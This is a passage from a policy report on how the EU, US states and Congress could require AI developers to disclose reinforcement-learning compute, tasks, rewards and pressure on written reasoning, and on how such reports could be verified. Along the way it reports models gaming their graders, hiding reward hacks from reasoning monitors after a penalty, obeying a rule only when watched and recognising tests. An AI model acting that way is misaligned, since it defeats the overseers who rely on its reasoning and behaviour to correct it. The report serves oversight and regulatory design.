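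For RL, the practical issue is whether New York's new office could still use its power to add reporting requirements:

| Proposal | Effect on state law | Could New York require reports on RL? |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Overrides state laws on AI development for three years | Almost certainly not during that time |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Bars new state duties in three areas, including transparency about catastrophic risks | Probably not |
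| FRONTIER (revised), MONITOR and SAFE AI, December | Leave stronger state laws in place | Yes |

The July version could have left regulators knowing less about RL than under state law alone, because it would have blocked the most promising state power without itself requiring any report on training methods. Its supporters could reply that the federal department would have had similar powers to add requirements, and that one national questionnaire is better than fifty, but this is a good argument only if the department would have used those powers.

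A New York rule on RL could also have given Congress something to copy. Many of the FRONTIER Act's reporting provisions already resemble those in state law, which also leave out training methods.

### The five questions at federal level

As of 6 December 2026, no federal rule requires a developer to answer any of the five questions. The table shows what the government could have learned under the 2024 proposal, what the accord now provides, and what the July text of the FRONTIER Act would add.

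| Question | 2024 proposal, had it taken effect | White House accord | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Total training compute | At least that a run exceeded 10^26 operations. An exact figure if the bureau asked. | No. | Only that it exceeded 10^26 operations, unless a verifier recorded the figure. |
| 2. Compute spent on RL | Yes, if the bureau asked, possibly before RL began. | No. | Only through a verifier or a new regulation. |
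| 3. Kinds and lengths of RL tasks | Yes, if the bureau asked. | No. | The same as for question 2. |
| 4. What was rewarded and how it was graded | Probably in outline, if the bureau asked. | No, unless a company shares an auditor's findings. | Potentially in full for the largest developers, if a verifier examined the scoring code. |
| 5. Whether the written reasoning was rewarded or penalised | Yes, if the bureau thought to ask. | Only if a company includes it in its published controls. | Only through a verifier or a new regulation. |

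## What developers have disclosed about reinforcement learning in practice

No federal reporting requirement is in force and the state laws don't cover training methods, so the public depends mostly on what developers choose to publish. In 2026 several developers released facts about their training that the law did not clearly require. These facts are useful, but outsiders can rarely compare them across companies. For example, one company has given a ceiling on total compute, and another has described an experiment on written reasoning.

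### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) is the broadest measure of how much developers disclose. Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton compile the index, and its third edition scores 13 companies on 100 indicators. The researchers ask each company to submit a report on itself. If a company doesn't, they gather the public information themselves, using an AI agent to find what they miss.

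The average score was 41 out of 100, down 17 points from 2024. IBM scored 95, and the other twelve companies averaged about 36. Scores fell partly because the researchers added new indicators and raised the standard for several old ones. Companies also cooperated less. Only 30 percent of those contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent the year before.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists training compute among the weakest areas of transparency, along with training data and what happens after release. The average score for compute had earlier risen from 17 to 51 percent in six months, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a Tech Policy Press article on the index's second edition. Because the indicators have since changed, it is hard to tell how much of that gain companies later reversed.

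Six companies, including Google, OpenAI and xAI, earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. The five developers that release their models' weights outscored the other eight on average, but two of them, DeepSeek and Alibaba, scored only 32 and 26.

These results date from December 2025, a month before SB 53 took effect, so they are a baseline for the state laws and can't show whether those laws have worked. They are also only a rough guide to RL disclosure, because the index's summary of findings doesn't cover RL separately. xAI tied for last with 14 points, but it has voluntarily disclosed one of the more useful facts about RL compute.

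### Public answers to the five questions

That fact circulates second-hand. A commenter in tdko, in *tdko's Shortform*, a discussion thread, recalls xAI saying that it spent similar amounts of compute on pretraining and RL for Grok. Anthropic's figure for total compute comes from a post by its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Google's statements about its Gemini 4 Argon model come from Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Together with a training summary that EU law requires, these sources offer at least a partial answer to each question:

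| Question | A public answer | What that answer doesn't settle |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Total training compute | Anthropic: most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP. | Which models, and how much each one took |
| 2. Compute spent on RL | xAI: about as much as on pretraining, for Grok. | The amounts, and which operations xAI counted |
| 3. Kinds and lengths of RL tasks | Anthropic: RL data for Claude Opus 5 included "prompts and preference data". | Whether there were other kinds of task, and how long any of them were |
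| 4. What was rewarded and how it was graded | Google: in rare cases during training, Gemini 4 Argon tried to game its grading. | What the graders rewarded |
| 5. Whether the written reasoning was rewarded or penalised | Google: it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. | Whether it ever rewards particular reasoning |

No model has information in every row. A regulator comparing Grok with Claude on RL compute would have a ratio for Grok and an upper limit on total training compute for Claude.

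Longer documents don't necessarily contain more about training. In Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the section on model training starts on page 8 and the next section starts on page 9. Google placed the training section in a chapter on safety and security mitigations, and the EU Code also requires the most detail about training done for that purpose.

### Anthropic's ceiling on total compute

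Anthropic's figure covers most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, and many took "considerably less" than 10^26 FLOP. It was initially unclear whether the figure included RL, but *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified on social media that it did.

The laws in California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. If Anthropic counts compute roughly as those laws do, the figure means that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 are not frontier models, and SB 53 did not require a transparency report for them. Anthropic would still have its company-wide duties as long as at least one of its models is above the threshold. The EU threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of them, although "considerably less" leaves some doubt. According to Radar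 Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan attributes the low totals to rapid progress in algorithms and argues that compute is no longer a sufficient indicator of what a model can do.

Outsiders had estimated much more compute. Vladimir Nesov, who estimates training compute from chip specifications and the prices companies charge, had put the Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. In a reply to backslashN, he accepted that several of them were probably below 10^26. He cut his estimate of the hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 H100 chips to about 25,000, and of active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion. He also had to change his assumptions about the precision of the arithmetic, how busy the chips were and the amount of training text per parameter.

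So a careful outsider was off by a factor of three or more on the total. RL is even harder to estimate this way. Prices give clues to a model's size because larger models cost more to run, but a model of a given size costs about the same per token however its developer trained it.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

The most informative disclosure of the year about reward design concerns a mistake. In one of Google's training runs, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, as Dragan and Popa describe. Google later went back to this run to find out what the penalty had done. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from the safety report:

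- Terms related to hacking became 61 percent less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26 percent more common.
- The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

Suppose the model hacked its reward 1,000 times in some number of tasks at the start of training. It would have left 112 of those hacks unmentioned in its reasoning. If hacking then rose by 26 percent, the same number of tasks at the end of training would include 1,260 hacks, with about 459 unmentioned, roughly four times as many as at the start. These numbers are approximate because the 26 percent refers to signs of hacking, not confirmed cases. But a monitor that only searched the reasoning for suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

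The penalty was the likely cause, because in a similar Google run where the reasoning was no longer visible to whatever applied the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. The run was small, and Google wrote that it was "not part of any production model".

### Did any law require Google to disclose it?

That last detail decides most of the legal question, since the reporting duties mostly attach to models that a company releases. The table compares the actual run with a hypothetical case in which the same accident affected a released model with systemic risk, large enough to count as a frontier model in the two states:

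| Duty | The actual run | The same accident in a released model |
|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | No, because the run did not contribute to a released model. | Doubtful. |
| EU Model Report: mitigations and their limitations | Arguable, if Google relies on reading the reasoning. | Yes, on the same condition. |
| EU Model Report: changes to the wider risk picture | Only if the finding was material. | The same, but materiality would be easier to show. |
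| Answer to a Commission request | Only if the request covered experiments. | Yes, if the Commission asked. |
| California and New York transparency reports | No. | No. |
| California and New York incident reports | No. | Very unlikely. |

The doubt about technical documentation comes from the wording of Annex XI, which covers a developer's "key design choices" and what the model is "designed to optimise for". A bug that changed what the model learned is not a design choice, so a developer could describe its intended rewards accurately and leave the bug out. The better reading is that a developer who knows about the bug should record it under "other relevant details related to the training", but the developer would again decide what is relevant.

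For the run Google described, the requirement most likely to apply is the part of the Model Report on the wider risk picture. Google has signed the Code, which lists information about whether mitigations work as an example of what belongs in that part. Google could reply that its finding changed little, since researchers had already warned that penalising a model's reasoning can teach it to hide things. That seems reasonable. A measured effect from a leading developer is better evidence than a warning, but it is hard to call the omission of one small experiment a breach.

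Even if the duty applied, Google would have owed the information to the AI Office, not the public. A formal request might well have failed to reveal it, too. The sample request to Model A's developer asks whether written reasoning ever affected a score, "even by accident", but only in RL that contributed to Model A. A company could truthfully answer no without disclosing an experiment like Google's.

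If the law also covered experiments, and every worrying result triggered a report, companies would have a reason to stop looking for such results. Google learned about the effect only because it chose to analyse an old run. Arnold and Llerena identified the same problem with risk assessments under the state laws. A narrower duty to disclose accidents that affected a released model would avoid most of this problem, though it would not have produced Google's disclosure.

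Even a complete answer to question 5 may become less informative, because a promise never to penalise a model's written reasoning protects less if the model does more of its reasoning where nobody can read it. In September 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", which lets a model work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

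### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models over several years, data that companies rarely share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, proposed that developers use this measure as a basis for shared safety standards. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position.

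Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, one takes the probability p that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log p:

L = −(1/n) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)

A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 corresponds to a typical probability of about 41 percent for the right token. Perplexity is the same measurement on a different scale.

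Two days later, Cotra and Denain (2026) published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for the research group METR. It covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Two straight lines fitted to the released models show loss falling by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Radar Digital gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times, and notes that measures of the models' capabilities did not speed up as much.

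Others could then argue about the cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, objected that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, so the sudden drop could be two years of ordinary progress arriving at once. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artefact. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubted that, but noted that the test sample was small and that OpenAI had changed how it splits text into tokens during that time. With a dated series on a fixed test, they could all find a change, estimate its size and propose explanations that later data might rule out, without needing access to OpenAI's systems.

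Thezvi called on Anthropic to publish its own figures, and Kaplan did so on 4 December, describing the post as a response in kind. The lowest point on Anthropic's curve represents a system it uses only internally, and OpenAI's data also include an internal model. The EU Code would not require a Model Report on either unless the company released it. Each company measured loss on its own data, so outsiders can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights.

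### What a loss curve leaves out

Developers measure pretraining loss before RL begins, so it doesn't reflect how much RL a model later receives. Of the two invented models, Model B had more pretraining and would probably have the lower loss. It would therefore look more advanced, even though Model A received ten times as much RL.

Something similar has happened with real models. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures from Kaplan's post. The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number:

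| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, while GPT-4.5 had a better loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. Two facts weaken the comparison. Anthropic is a competitor arguing against OpenAI's proposal, and the tests used different settings for different models. But the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is large, and thezvi reached a similar conclusion from OpenAI's data alone, that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining.

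Kaplan therefore warns that if developers agreed to limit pretraining loss, they could respond by pretraining smaller models and using more RL, which might be less safe. A reporting rule sets no limit, so it wouldn't create the same pressure. But a government that collected only loss figures would have seen very little change at OpenAI in the years when RL was transforming its models.

### Estimating RL from outside

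Since 2025, public figures for RL compute have ranged from a few percent of pretraining compute for DeepSeek's R1-Zero to rough parity for xAI's Grok. For Grok, RL made up about half of the combined FLOP if xAI was comparing FLOP, but only about 29 percent if it was comparing chip-hours and had the utilisation rates that the Thomson developers estimated for continued pretraining and their first RL stage.

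There is less evidence for other companies. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, an online discussion, guesses that RL compute had nearly caught up with pretraining for Grok 4 "and possibly GPT-5". A company statement supports the guess about Grok, but the guess about GPT-5 seems to be an inference from how quickly models were improving.

That kind of inference is weak because several things changed at once. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress sped up around the time developers began using RL more heavily, letting models use more compute when answering, and having them write out their reasoning. One of Epoch's four measures, based on a set of unusual machine learning tasks, showed no acceleration. Epoch suggests this may be because those tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, a set-up that recent RL has not focused on.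 If so, the kinds of RL task matter as much as the amount of compute, and outsiders mostly don't know those either.

The missing figures could help explain why Anthropic's models began improving faster. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. A popular explanation for the second jump is that AI coding agents had started to speed up AI research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic had scaled up RL a year later than OpenAI. The first explanation suggests that progress could keep reinforcing itself, while the second suggests a one-off gain. Anthropic's loss curve can't distinguish between these explanations, but figures for the RL compute used on each Claude model since 2024 would show whether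 it jumped when the rate of improvement did.

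## How to write and check a requirement that covers reinforcement learning

Developers' disclosures about RL are hard to compare, partly because no regulator has defined what they should count. A drafter could fix that by defining RL, setting a rule for counting its compute, and adding a short form that covers tasks, rewards and written reasoning. Checking the answers would be harder than drafting the requirement, and rewards would be much harder to check than compute.

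### What to report

The definition has to cover what developers do, whatever they call it. This wording would work:

> **Reinforcement learning** is any training in which a model produces outputs, a person or program scores or ranks them, and the scores or rankings affect how the developer adjusts the model or which outputs the model trains on. **RL compute** is all the computation used to produce those outputs, score or rank them, and adjust the model. It includes computation for outputs the developer discarded, and covers every run that contributed to the released model.

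Counting discarded outputs follows the Commission's approach to synthetic data. Counting the graders settles a question the Commission's guidelines leave open. Graders can use a lot of compute. According to the figures in *Thomson*, RL took 44 percent of the compute the developers added to an existing open model, and judge models took about an eighth of that RL compute.

Here is the form, filled in for Model A. It adds some invented details, including graders a tenth of Model A's size that read about half of each software rollout and conversation.

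| Item | What the developer reports | Model A |
|---|---|---|
| RL compute (question 2) | FLOP to two significant figures, split into generating rollouts, updating the model and grading. Total chip-hours. A margin of error for each. | Generating 2.0 × 10^24, updating 6.0 × 10^24, grading 8.0 × 10^22. 1.1 × 10^7 H100-hours. All within 20 percent. |
| Rollouts (question 3) | For each kind of task: the number of rollouts, their average and longest length in tokens and hours, and the tools available | Software: 10^8 rollouts, averaging 60,000 tokens and 40 minutes, the longest 500,000 tokens and 6 hours, with a code editor and terminal. Mathematics and science: 3 × 10^8, averaging 10,000 tokens and 5 minutes, the longest 60,000 and half an hour, no tools. Conversations: 5 × 10^8, averaging 2,000 tokens and 1 minute, the longest 8,000 and 4 minutes, no tools. |
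| Rewards (question 4) | For each kind of task: everything that raised or lowered the score and by how much, whether the grader was an automatic test, a person or another model, and what signs of monitoring the model could see | Software: 1 for passing hidden tests (automatic), minus 0.5 if a monitor detected tampering with visible tests (another model). Mathematics and science: 1 for a matching answer (automatic). Conversations: up to 1 for helpfulness and up to 1 for following written rules (two other models), minus 0.2 for reasoning in the wrong language (automatic). No visible signs of monitoring. |
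| Written reasoning (question 5) | Whether it ever affected a score or the choice of outputs to train on, even by accident. If so, how, and in what share of rollouts and of tokens. | Yes, through the language penalty in conversations, which are 56 percent of rollouts and 10 percent of RL tokens. Otherwise no. |

For the compute row, the developer should also show how it calculated the figure, so that a regulator can redo the arithmetic. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends an itemised report that gives, for each activity, its purpose, the calculation, the evidence behind any estimates and the final figure.

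A developer that reports the length of its rollouts should also report the length of the whole task each one came from, because a rollout may cover only part of a task. In *Thomson*, some RL rollouts started from states recorded partway through earlier research tasks, while others ran a whole task under a one-hour limit. If developers reported only rollout length, one could cut a week-long task into a thousand pieces, score each piece, and report a thousand short rollouts.

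The reward row is based on *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026), which recommends that researchers list every reward component, its scale and timing, and all constraints on the system. The entry on signs of monitoring is an addition to the paper's list, prompted by the model that learned to obey a company rule only when watched.

A list of components can also help a reader guess what a model will learn first. The *Thomson* developers rewarded their models for citing sources, with separate scores for things like format and whether the source supported the claim. Attaching a citation is easier than finding the right one, and in the smaller model the share of claims without a citation fell from about 13 percent to 1 percent, mostly in the first half of that stage of RL. The share of claims that the cited source fully supported rose from 47 to 65 percent.

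The item on written reasoning needs the most careful wording. In ordinary RL, no grader scores the reasoning, but training still shapes it because the model learns whatever reasoning leads to a high-scoring answer, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains. If a regulator asked whether RL had influenced the reasoning, every developer of a reasoning model would have to say yes. The useful question is whether the content of the reasoning affected a score or a choice of training data. That question would cover process reward models, which *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* describes as scoring the intermediate steps. Model A's developer has to give the share in two units because conversations are short. If it could choose only one, it could make the same penalty look widespread or minor.

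### Four ways the answers could mislead

In direct preference optimisation, a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Many developers would call this fine-tuning, but under the definition above it is RL, at least where the graded answers are the model's own. Erben and colleagues describe how the research institute AllenAI used it to train Tülu 405B. The model and several others answered a set of prompts, a capable model graded the answers, and the developers trained Tülu to prefer the better answer in each pair. Developers should list each technique separately, so that a regulator can tell a brief round of preference training from months of practice on coding tasks.

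If a developer relabelled RL as fine-tuning, the reported fine-tuning stage would tend to look unusually large. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B on examples took only about 1 percent as much compute as pretraining it. If Model A's developer reported all its RL as fine-tuning, the compute reported for that stage would be a third of the compute used for pretraining.

**An RL-trained teacher.** Suppose the developer trains a new Model D entirely on text written by Model A. The developer could truthfully report no RL for Model D, even though Model D might have picked up habits that Model A learned in RL, much as some models in *Countdown-Code* learned to cheat from worked examples. Casper and colleagues give a real example of this kind of omission. DeepSeek trained V3 partly on outputs from R1, but the widely quoted $6 million budget for V3 leaves out the compute used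 for R1.

The Commission does not count the training of a teacher model towards the student's total, for good practical reasons. A reporting rule can still cover the teacher by having the developer attach the teacher's form without adding the figures together. If the teacher belongs to another company, the developer can at least name it and say how many tokens came from it. A model that performs unusually well for its declared compute might have an undisclosed teacher, and Erben and colleagues suggest such performance as a trigger for investigation. However, better algorithms have the same effect, so this would only be a reason to ask the developer whether there was a teacher.

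**Thousands of environments.** Model A's form has a single row for software, but suppose that row covers 5,000 environments with their own tests, and in 20 of them the model can edit the hidden tests. The description of the reward is accurate only for the other 4,980. No official would read 5,000 descriptions, so the regulator should take a random sample. A sample of 100 environments would have about a one in three chance of including a flawed one, and a sample of 500 would have about an 88 percent chance. The developer should have to file a complete, sealed list before the regulator chooses the sample, or it could remove the flawed ones. It should also report any flaws it knows about.

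**Changes during the run.** If Model A's developer added the tampering penalty a third of the way through training, a description of the final reward would not show that tampering had gone unpenalized until then. A regulator could not simply make developers fix their rewards in advance, because developers change rewards for good reasons, such as closing a loophole. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for verifying training, doesn't require researchers to fix a procedure at the start because they often search for a good one as they go.

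The form therefore needs a dated log of changes to tasks, graders and rewards, with the RL compute used up to each change. The log should also include bugs like Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning. An auditor could compare the log with the version history of the scoring code.

### Checking the compute a developer declares

Erben and colleagues divide verification into checking declared training runs and finding undeclared ones. For declared runs, they would compare the hardware-based and parameter-based estimates and treat a more than tenfold difference as evidence of non-compliance, but estimates made in good faith can differ by a factor of two. A regulator could make a third estimate from the electricity used, since Annex XI already covers energy consumption.

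For RL, this comparison works only if the developer reports hardware separately for each stage. Suppose Model A's developer declares a tenth of its real RL compute, 8 × 10^23 FLOP, but reports its chip-days honestly. At 40 percent utilisation in pretraining and 20 percent in RL, as assumed earlier, the calculation looks like this:

| What the regulator compares | Honest figures | RL understated tenfold |
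|---|---|---|
| Total FLOP and total chip-days | 32% utilisation | 25% utilisation |
| RL FLOP and RL chip-days | 20% utilisation | 2% utilisation |

Both totals look normal. In the RL row, 2 percent is absurdly low, and an official would ask where the missing operations went.

A more careful developer could move nine-tenths of the RL chip-days into the pretraining column as well. Pretraining would then appear to run at 25 percent utilisation and RL at 20 percent, and neither would look suspicious. To catch this, the regulator would need records that the developer did not write.

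Cloud companies keep data on their customers' hardware and usage for billing. Erben and colleagues think regulators could use such data to estimate the size of a workload and distinguish large training runs from other work. Distinguishing reinforcement learning from pretraining would require more detailed data, but dates alone might help. If the chips were still busy two months after pretraining was supposed to have ended, the developer would have to explain why.

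The main difficulty is getting access to these records. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues say the AI Office's legal authority to obtain cloud data is unclear. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud provider for records as proof. These records would be less convincing for a company like Google, which owns its cloud provider.

### Finding RL that nobody declared

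*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that organisations with large computing clusters declare what they own and what they use it for. A verifier would check that the declared uses are accurate and that nothing is missing. Erben and colleagues suggest building the list of owners from public announcements (such as Meta's plan to acquire 350,000 H100 chips), disclosures by chip sellers, identity checks on large cloud customers and, as a last resort, satellite images and energy tracking.

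Knowing who owns the chips doesn't reveal how the owners use them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting", in which data centre operators keep a register of workloads and show that enough of their chip-hours went to work other than a large training run. A data centre that all parties trust could rerun parts of the declared work to confirm that it happened.

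RL is hard to find this way because it can be a small part of a large company's computing. A company with 100,000 H100s has about 876 million chip-hours a year. All of Model A's RL would take 11 million, or 1.3 percent, so a register with a 5 percent error could miss it completely.

Generating rollouts also looks much like answering customers, since the model writes text in both cases. The same study suggests limiting the connections between small groups of chips so that they can't exchange updates fast enough to train a large model together. That would hinder the training step in RL, but probably not rollout generation, because each group could write text on its own. A company could therefore disguise much of its RL as ordinary use.

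### Checking what was rewarded

An auditor checking a reward has to start from the developer's own records. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes that developers cryptographically sign records of the data, code, settings and logs behind a model. The proposal has no separate entry for rewards, but the scoring program would presumably count as code. A signed fingerprint of that program would let an auditor detect later changes to it.

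The auditor also needs to know that the logs are genuine. In Proof-of-Learning, the developer saves snapshots of the model and the data used between them, and a verifier reruns some of the steps and compares the results. But *SciCheck* cites research showing that a dishonest developer can forge logs that pass this check for less than the cost of honest training. *ReplayAudit* (2026) has the developer seal its records before the auditor chooses which parts to replay.

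*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) presents software that does this kind of checking with fairly little overhead. The software takes a compact fingerprint of the model at every update, links the fingerprints so that later edits break the chain, and reruns a random sample of updates. On a model with 2 billion parameters, it made training at most 19 percent slower and used at most 11 percent more memory. Those figures may not hold for Model A, which has 50 times as many active parameters. The practical version also assumes that the developer can't tamper with a protected program running on its own machines. Full cryptographic proofs would require less trust, but according to *OVIG* (2026), they still take too much computation for routine use on large models.

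Even if these methods worked perfectly at Model A's size, they would mainly establish that a particular rollout and score led to a particular update. An auditor could rerun the hidden tests to confirm that the score was 1, but someone would have to read the rollout to find out whether the model solved the problem or cheated on the tests.

Staff can fill some of the gaps. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that outsiders could verify claims about a model's design without seeing it, by interviewing employees and giving them a way to report false claims. An auditor could use the same approach for question 5 by asking several engineers separately whether any grader ever read the model's reasoning. The auditor would be misled only if all of them lied or didn't know. Erben and colleagues also recommend protected channels for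 whistleblowers, and the AI Act already applies the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of its rules.

Outsiders can check a compute figure against chip purchases, electricity use and cloud bills, and can calculate it in several ways, but they have almost no evidence of what a developer rewarded and no independent way to calculate what it intended. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) scores 21 possible disclosures from 1 to 5 on several qualities. Training pressure on written reasoning scores 5 for informativeness but only 1 for whether an outsider could verify it, and details of RL environments score 4 and 2. These scores are one researcher's judgement, reviewed by a co-author, but they fit the state of the technology. A regulator should treat the RL compute figure as something it can audit, and the reward description mainly as a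 statement for which it can hold the developer responsible.

### Objections

**Trade secrets and leaks.** Others in the field share Rohin Shah's worry that companies' methods will leak. Casper and colleagues favour detailed accounting but list information security among its drawbacks. Davies and Bearman note Anthropic's warning that sharing a model's architecture with evaluators carries a high risk of accidental leaks.

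The requirement should treat the items differently, depending on how much each would help a competitor. A competitor would gain something from learning that Model A's developer spent a quarter of its compute on RL, but xAI has voluntarily disclosed a similar ratio for Grok. The scoring code and the list of 5,000 environments would be far more valuable, so auditors should inspect them at the company instead of collecting copies. Some risk would remain. Redwood Research accepts that its proposal would reveal some intellectual property and argues that the public interest justifies it.

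Publishing a model's written reasoning would give developers a motive to tidy it up. The *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, advises developers not to train this reasoning to "look nice" and for that reason declines to recommend publishing it. This is a good argument against publishing raw rollouts, but not against telling a regulator in confidence whether training affected them.

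Erben and colleagues argue that regulators should track only substantial uses of compute, because every extra check adds expense. The compute row should be cheap to fill in, though. The *Thomson* developers broke down compute by stage for a model they trained on at most 256 chips at once. Describing thousands of environments would cost far more, which is another reason to sample them. The duty could also apply only to models with systemic risk, and exempt techniques that together use less than 1 percent of total compute. This exemption would keep Model B's RL in the record, unlike the 20 percent exemption that Erben and colleagues propose.

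The categories in a reporting rule can go out of date, so a rule based on current RL could miss the main source of later progress. Erben and colleagues admit that they would probably have made different recommendations a year earlier. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that none of the existing threshold laws attaches duties to the compute a model uses after training, although extra compute at that stage can make the model more capable.

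A definition based on scoring and adjusting should last longer than a list of techniques, and regulators could review the form twice a year. The item on written reasoning may become outdated first, if models come to reason less in text. Regulators would also have to ask about post-training to apply some proposed updates to the thresholds. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) suggests covering models above 10^26 FLOP of pretraining, plus smaller ones, perhaps above 10^24, whose post-training lets them benefit from a lot of compute when answering.

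Another option is to require tests of the model instead of a description of its training. Davies and Bearman come close to this view. From 21 candidate disclosures, they recommend ones about access, architecture and test results, but none about rewards or training pressure. They rate a description of post-training well below a before-and-after comparison of how faithfully the model's reasoning reflects its thinking. The comparison measures the effect of post-training without requiring the developer to reveal its method.

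For question 5, measurement is probably worth more than the developer's word. But a test result doesn't show what caused it. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier models, and a regulator deciding how to respond would want to know whether the architecture or the training was the cause. Tests are also unreliable when a model recognises that it is being tested. *OVIG* points out that evidence from a finished model's behaviour does not by itself establish that the developer followed the training process it declared. A regulator should ask for both test results and the developer's account, and spend more of its effort on the tests.

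**One option is to regulate companies instead of models.** Casper and colleagues raise it because a developer may have many nearly identical models, and separate duties for each could be redundant. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) likewise calls for auditors to take a "comprehensive, organizational-level perspective". This would help with RL because a company-wide report could cover teacher models, abandoned experiments and models used only internally, which don't fit well into a report on one released model. It would also make RL harder to hide, because the company would have to account for all its chip-hours at once.

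But a company-wide figure would not show what any particular model had learned to do for reward. The company would still need a definition of RL and a counting rule. A sensible requirement would have each company report one yearly total of its RL compute and complete the full form for each model with systemic risk.

### Changing the EU rules without a new law

The European Commission could introduce most of this under its existing powers. Article 53(5) of the AI Act lets it adopt delegated acts on how developers measure and calculate what they document under Annex XI, particularly compute and energy, so that the documentation is "comparable and verifiable". The counting rule for RL fits this power well. The Commission could require developers to calculate the compute for each training stage separately and keep a record of their calculations, which would answer question 2 without adding a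 new subject to the Annex.

Questions 3 to 5 would need Article 53(6), which lets the Commission amend Annex XI in light of technological developments. It could replace the ambiguous item on "model adaptations", which applies only to models with systemic risk, with something like this:

> For each form of reinforcement learning, the developer must report the compute used; the number and length of rollouts; everything that raised or lowered the score, and who or what decided the score; whether the content of the model's written reasoning affected a score or the selection of training data; and the date of any material change to these.

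Delegated acts may change only non-essential parts of a law, and a developer might object that disclosing rewards is a major new duty. The Commission could reasonably reply that the Annex already covers training techniques and what a model is designed to optimise for, so the amendment would mostly specify how much detail to give. The growth of RL since the Act became law in 2024 is also a clear case of technological development.

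Either act would take time, because the Commission has to consult experts from the member states, and the European Parliament or the Council can then block it within three months, or six if either asks for an extension. Once in force, the act would bind every developer with a model covered by the relevant part of the Annex, including Meta, which has not signed the Code of Practice.

Under a delegated act, the AI Office would still have to request the file containing the information. The Office could revise the Code so that developers send the information automatically, most simply by adding the form to Measure 7.1, the Model Report's item on training. The first review of the Code is due by summer 2027, and the taskforce of signatories could act sooner. But a company that disliked the new form could withdraw from the Code.

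The two routes work best together. Delegated acts would set the definitions for everyone, and developers would send their answers to the AI Office under the Code when they release a model. If New York's new office adopted a reporting rule under section 1429, it could use the same definitions, and a developer could then fill in one form for both offices.
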